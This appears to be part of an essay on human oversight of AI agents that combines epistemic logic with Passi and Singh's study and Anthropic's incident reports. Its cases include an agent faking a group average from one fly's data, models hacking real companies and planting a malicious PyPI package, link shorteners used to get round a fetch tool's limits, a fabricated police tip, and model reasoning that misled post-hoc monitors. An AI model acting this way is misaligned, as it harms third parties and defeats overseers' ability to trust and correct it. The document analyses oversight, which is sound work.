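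In one task, the agents analysed videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. They were supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average these speeds over the group. One agent instead used a single fly's data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures fell within the benchmark's margin of error, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they went through the steps of the run.

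An overseer h who sees only the output file has the same information whether the agent averaged all the flies or copied one, because either result looks acceptable. K_h bad is therefore false in the run where the agent copied one, however much h knows about flies. h could tell the two runs apart from the log of the agent's steps, but reading such logs takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

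Passi and Singh call reviewing a finished run post-hoc auditing. Real-time monitoring is harder because the overseer has to interpret the same mass of detail while there is still time to act. The project's lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, showed them a simple check that could help. In a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so if the curves do not alternate, something has already gone wrong.

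A weaker reading of Article 14 would accept this plot as a warning sign, but it does not reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between the two without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the curves still alternate, even though each label describes the wrong moment.

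Passi and Singh's third practice, steering, means setting limits and giving directions before the agent starts. The team disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A detailed prompt prevents some mistakes, but it may contain so much of the solution that the agent's success shows little about the agent. With a sparse prompt, the agent must choose more of the method itself, which makes its wrong assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more because it used more tokens.

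Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- Knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, and of how it tends to fail.
- Observation of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as its output.
- Control over how it works, for example through limits on its tools.
- Intervention in time to correct a failure.

In epistemic logic, observation determines the overseer's local state, and much of what Passi and Singh call knowledge concerns which runs are possible. The knowledge operator K cannot express control or intervention, because these are abilities. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A provider may therefore find it much easier to supply the stop button that Article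 14 requires than the information overseers need to decide when to press it.

The study describes individual cases. It could not estimate how often the reviewers missed a mistake, because a shortcut that gave a good result would have counted as a success if nobody opened the log for that run.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published much more detailed records of what its own staff missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a secret piece of data. The testers told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, it did have access. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident:

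- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
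- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The testers' picture of the exercise left out the runs in which the model reached the internet, so under that picture they counted as knowing things they did not know. The omission also affects how a person would read the log, because a log full of break-ins in a sealed simulation is a sign that the model is doing well at the test. A tester who read every line could still have concluded that nobody outside was in danger, unless they noticed that some of the addresses were real.

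On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review two days later and the next day identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the logs for about three months or more. As far as Anthropic reports, nobody had read the logs closely enough to notice. The runs involved lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone following one live might have had time to stop it.

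The fourth incident, from January, took longer to find because the July search did not cover all the runs with internet access. Staff found the missing runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further case as serious. No person could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the overseers' knowledge here is algorithmic and only as good as the procedure that produced it. The scan found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases cannot establish how many others it would miss.

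PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after roughly an hour, but PyPI learned only later, from Anthropic, that an AI model had uploaded it. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three companies in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic notified the companies and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, on 27 July. Only three days passed between finding the incidents and reporting them, so nearly all of the delay was in finding them.

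Including the internet in the epistemic model solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers knew that it had internet access, but not how it would use it.

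### What the developer thought the model believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test environment. Its models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they believed it. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on the model's own statements.

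The change came from further experiments on the same transcripts, in which the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool outputs without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue.

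A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested whether a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the incidents. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A second set, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. Passi and Singh similarly warn that an audit should not rely on an agent's own account of its actions.

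### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less serious behaviour on real websites. In some cases a model used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. An analyst who modelled the agent from the tool's rules but did not think of short links would have left out runs that happened.

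The best-known case involves a false tip about a murder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

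The main dates come from the police and Anthropic. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) gives the date Anthropic notified the police. The date Anthropic found the tip is less certain. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic found it more than two months after the model sent it, which would put the discovery between 18 September and 7 October.

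| Date | Anthropic | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Has a record of the run, but has not found the tip | Receive the tip, which goes to spam |
| Probably after 18 September | Finds the tip | Still do not know its source |
| 7 October | Notifies the police | Learn that an AI model wrote it |
| 9 October | Publishes its report | Call the delay "unacceptable" |

We can apply the requirement that an observer learns of every fault within D steps by letting φ be "the agent is sending a false tip" and one step be a day. The police learned the truth after 81 days, so the requirement fails for them in this run if D is 80 or less. Anthropic's delay was probably between 62 and 81 days, so a company that had set D at 90 would have met the requirement.

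Ninety days would be far too long for a false tip, which can do harm within days if a detective reads it and starts looking for a suspect or calls the victim's family. The police say this tip had been flagged as spam, so they did not pass it on for investigation. The flag limited the damage, but Anthropic could not learn from it what its agent had done.

The delay figure for Anthropic is based only on what a person there or a monitoring program had examined. If Anthropic's local state included every stored transcript, the delay would be zero, because anyone reading the transcript on 18 July could have seen that a language model had not witnessed anything in Philadelphia.

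The model also may not have broken any explicit rule. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that checked for logins, new accounts, personal data and purchases would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic decided only afterwards that the model should not have submitted the form. Better logs would not have fixed this, because the definition of "bad" did not yet include that submission.

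*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The boundary was clear enough for a program to check. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". For now, it is relying on removing bad runs rather than detecting them.

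### What other people can find out

Most people who depend on an agent have far less information than its developer. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, surveyed 30 widely used agents through public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. These figures describe agents available at the end of 2025, and some developers may tell customers more in private. But an overseer with only the public documents for one of the 25 agents would struggle to know its limitations, which Article 14 expects overseers to know.

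Disclosure after an incident is also uneven. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved US government websites and notified each agency. It did not publicly name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. METR's agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it, while the public can read only the transcript of the PyPI attack. There are good reasons for some of these differences, but they mean that a company using Claude cannot check most of Anthropic's account for itself.

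Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, companies settle access to logs, what counts as an incident, and who may demand an independent review. This would let a company combine its records with the developer's while the events are still recent, which would help turn distributed knowledge into knowledge that somebody has. It would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who were not customers and had no contract with anyone.

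### Which incidents come to light

Anthropic's July review started because of another company's disclosure, and the January incident surfaced because staff were gathering files for an outside reviewer. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the October cases also came out of a review that began in July. A rise in reported incidents may therefore reflect more searching rather than worse behaviour. The known delays are also a biased sample because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet, whose delays could be longer than any of these.

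The incidents are weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review led to a known intrusion, or about one in 23,500, but these runs were hacking exercises, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it gives its released models. The October report includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, but none of these cases involved an ordinary company supervising an agent it had bought.

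The people who write the reports also have an interest in how they read. Anthropic's first account put most of the blame on a faulty environment, which was more comfortable for a company that sells the models. Anthropic corrected it six weeks later, to its own disadvantage, and METR's investigation may change the account again. That investigation is possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. A developer that deletes its logs, or never searches them, would have had no incidents to report.
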